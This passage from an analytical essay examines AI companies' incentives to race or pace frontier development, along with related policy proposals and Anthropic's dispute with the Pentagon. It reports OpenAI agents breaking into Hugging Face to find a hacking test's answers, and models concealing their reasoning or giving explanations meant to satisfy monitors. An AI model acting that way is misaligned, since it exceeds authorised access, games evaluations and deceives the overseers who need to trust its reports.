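Firms can also wait too long to pause. Suppose that above the threshold the risk of disaster is a constant 7 percent a year, and that firms discount the future at 20 percent. Two evenly matched firms would both pause if safety could catch up in less than about 14 months. If it would take longer, they would keep racing, because they would give up too much growth by pausing and would still be exposed to disaster during the pause.

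Hidden progress makes pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between the time when a firm develops a capability and the time when it deploys it, which is when the rival first sees it. During the lag, a firm can race in secret and build a lead that its rival never recovers. With the same invented numbers, joint pacing can survive these lags:

| Hazard per year | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| 5.2% | 3 months |
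| 6% | 17 months |
| 7% | 39 months |
| 10% or more | Any |

Delayed detection had a similar effect in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators track their internal research.

Profit alone probably won't lead real companies to pace until the danger is much greater than these examples suggest. If racing together made profits grow by 50 percent a year instead of 10, the lower cutoff would rise from 5 to 25 percent. Faster safety research lowers the cutoffs. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.75 halves both, so racing would no longer be an equilibrium at a constant hazard of 7 percent. The model also has no third firm that might overtake the two that slow down, and it counts only the firms' own losses. Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that executives who also cared about the people a disaster would kill would have reason to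 pace at a lower risk.

### Calls to slow down

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and more joined later. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines. *Pacing the Frontier* says that companies and countries are under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing it.

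The signatories did not ask their own employers to slow down. John Schulman of Thinking Machines said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about a possible need for coordination. Such knowledge helps when both racing and pacing are equilibria, because a firm that expects its rival to pace should pace too. But signing requires little sacrifice, so rivals can't learn much from it about what a company will do.

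In September a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic, publicly warning that AI endangered humanity. Unlike Rotblat, Coxon was free to explain why he left. Within days the heads of several rival companies were calling for slower development, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The resignation may have helped, but Amodei gave two other reasons in his first essay. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. He also cited a July incident in which OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the software platform Hugging Face to look for the answers. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over the internet.

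He proposed three steps, which need progressively wider agreement.

| Step | Who has to agree | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with an employee's access to each company | One company | Evaluators at work in Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Common standards and limits on pace among companies in democracies | Rival companies, probably with help from government | Proposals for a US law |
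| Coordination with authoritarian governments | The United States and China | A dialogue and a planned channel for incidents |

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. This was a sensible place to start because one company can do it alone and it shortens the time that progress stays hidden, although it doesn't slow anything by itself.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that companies needed to pace frontier development and promised to admit evaluators too. He said OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* quotes Elon Musk's full reply, "Dario is right", and notes that he endorsed no specific policy. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered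 the Hardest Test*. Of the three, only Altman made a promise that outsiders could check.

Governments were less receptive. Trump rejected a slowdown, and Romero quotes the Chinese state newspaper Global Times calling the plan an attempt to curb China's AI "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". This charge is partly fair. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants to keep China from overtaking the United States and its allies during any slowdown, and that he supports restrictions on chips for China and action against unauthorized distillation. Such measures would give American companies a larger lead, and so more time to work on safety, but they would also give China less reason to trust an American proposal for joint restraint.

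Amodei wants agreements with China, starting with narrow ones such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He considers an agreement to limit how fast AI improves itself much harder to reach, but argues that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage. That is plausible if both sides slow equally and can verify that the other has done so. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination when energy, manufacturing and alliances also matter.

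### Safety measure or cartel

It is normally illegal for competitors to agree to limit output, because doing so lets them keep prices high and newcomers out. AI companies have asked for an exemption from antitrust law to coordinate on safety. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls this request a ruse. *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argues that costly rules would protect Anthropic and other large companies from smaller ones that cannot afford to comply.

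The article also questions the evaluators' independence. METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face incident, takes no money from AI companies, but some of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to found Open Philanthropy, has since joined Anthropic, and his wife is the company's president, Amodei's sister. Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. These ties would give a rival reason to ask for other evaluators, though they do not show that METR or Accenture has hidden anything.

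Amodei's motive is hard to infer from the proposal, because a safety advocate and a cartel would both want rules that cover every serious competitor. If one company could ignore the limit, it would overtake the rest and the limit would protect nobody. The details of the rules are better evidence of motive. Requiring a licence for every developer would affect most newcomers, while a rule that applies only to the largest training runs would not. Companies could also report safety problems to one another without agreeing on prices or release dates.

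Others accept that Amodei may be sincere but still don't want him in charge. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with him that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei wrote. A leader can gain from a rule that freezes everyone's position. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, by contrast, the leader gives up its lead, because the follower can race until it catches up. Amodei says pacing should not sacrifice commercial advantage, which suggests he has something closer to a freeze in mind.

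### What had followed by December

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to improve its security and alignment (how well its behaviour matches human intentions). As a signal, the delay sacrifices more than an essay does, because it uses up part of Anthropic's lead. If the nearest American rival is three months behind, six weeks is almost half the lead. If a Chinese rival is six to twelve months behind, six weeks is 12 to 23 percent of the lead.

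The delay is small compared with the acceleration. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Work did not stop entirely, but even if it had stopped for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year at the new speed would bring as much progress as about 92 weeks at the old one.

Anthropic had raised $81 billion when it first sold shares to the public on 19 November, and its share price rose by 15.9 percent on the day it announced the delay. One day's trading can't show that the delay caused the rise, but it is evidence against the idea that a listed company can never slow down without an immediate loss.

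Amodei also set out principles for a law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists mandatory risk assessments, independent tests with government power to block unsafe models, embedded evaluators, safety thresholds that companies must meet before going further, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model is used to build its successor. A waiting period would bind both the leader and its rivals, so each would lose less than if it waited alone. But *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Representative Greg Casar thought they did too little and called again for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control.

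The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access that an employee has, because the companies have intellectual property to protect. In Coe and Vaynman's model, states face a similar trade-off between catching cheats and exposing secrets. Companies should find it easier to manage, because courts can enforce a confidentiality agreement against an evaluator.

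On 24 November, Axios reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees doubted their companies could safely release their strongest models. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarizes the report. Some of the models had concealed their reasoning or given explanations meant to satisfy the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use, and some wanted training to stop. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

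Anthropic is right about that, and internal use also makes pacing harder to sustain. When a company stops releasing its best models, rivals go longer without seeing its progress and may assume the worst. Fudenberg and Koh's model understates the danger of internal use because, in the version with hidden progress, only deployed systems create risk. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI had not released.

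### Companies and military work

The replaceability argument had an early test in 2018, when thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video. Google decided not to renew its contract and promised not to build AI for weapons. Other contractors, including Palantir, took on the work, and by 2026 Palantir's Maven system was helping to choose targets in Iran. Google's refusal may have affected when the armed forces got the technology, but it did not stop them from getting it.

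Other companies did not copy Google's restraint for long. OpenAI removed a general ban on military uses from its policies in January 2024, and Meta opened its models to US national security agencies that November. Google dropped its own pledge on weapons in February 2025. Hassabis, who would support pacing the following year, and a colleague defended the new policy in a post, citing global competition for leadership in AI and saying democracies should lead. In summer 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

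Anthropic accepted military work but would not allow Claude to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use the technology it bought for any lawful purpose. Talks broke down, and on 27 February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label that governments had previously reserved for foreign adversaries, and told military contractors to cut commercial ties with it.

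Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. Altman said the agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, so OpenAI may have copied some of Anthropic's restrictions while taking its place. How much it copied depends on the contract's wording and on who decides whether a particular use violates it.

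The exceptions were also narrow. The war on Iran began the day after Trump's order, and American planners still used Claude, inside Maven, to rank targets. People approved the strikes, so Claude was not a fully autonomous weapon. Anthropic's refusal limited two possible uses of Claude but did not keep it out of the war.

### What refusal cost, and whether a state can compel

Anthropic sued the government in two courts, with opposite results. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California called Hegseth's designation "illegal and baseless" and found that it was retaliation for the company's public criticism. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* adds that the government barred Anthropic without first giving it a chance to respond.

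On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under a different law. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends on what a company does, not why, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. The evidence, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that a refusal during an operation could cost lives. The dissenting judge thought this law also required malicious intent.

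The Pentagon's worry is reasonable, since an army needs to know that its equipment will work. This is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but a weaker one to forbid contractors to use Claude in work where neither disputed use could arise. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposes a rehearing, but Morse thinks the full court will probably grant one (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*).

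So far Anthropic has been able to afford its refusal. The contract at stake was worth at most 0.25% of what the company raised in November. The larger threat was losing customers that also work for the Pentagon, but the September ruling limits the ban to defence work. A company that sold mainly to armed forces would have had much more to lose and would probably have given way.

Exclusion punishes a company for refusing but doesn't force it to supply anything. The Defense Production Act of 1950, however, lets the US president require companies to accept defence orders and fill them first. Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic in February. Whether the act could force a company to retrain a model or remove its safeguards is untested. The Supreme Court limited such powers in 1952, when it stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress.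 Chinese companies have less protection, because a 2017 law requires organizations to support state intelligence work and companies cannot expect a court to rule against the government.

A government has little need to compel a company to do work that a competitor will do willingly. It would need compulsion if every capable company refused, and a court order would then be more effective at obtaining existing models than new ones. A company can hand over a finished model in a day, but building the next one requires researchers, who can resign, as Joseph Rotblat did from the Manhattan Project.
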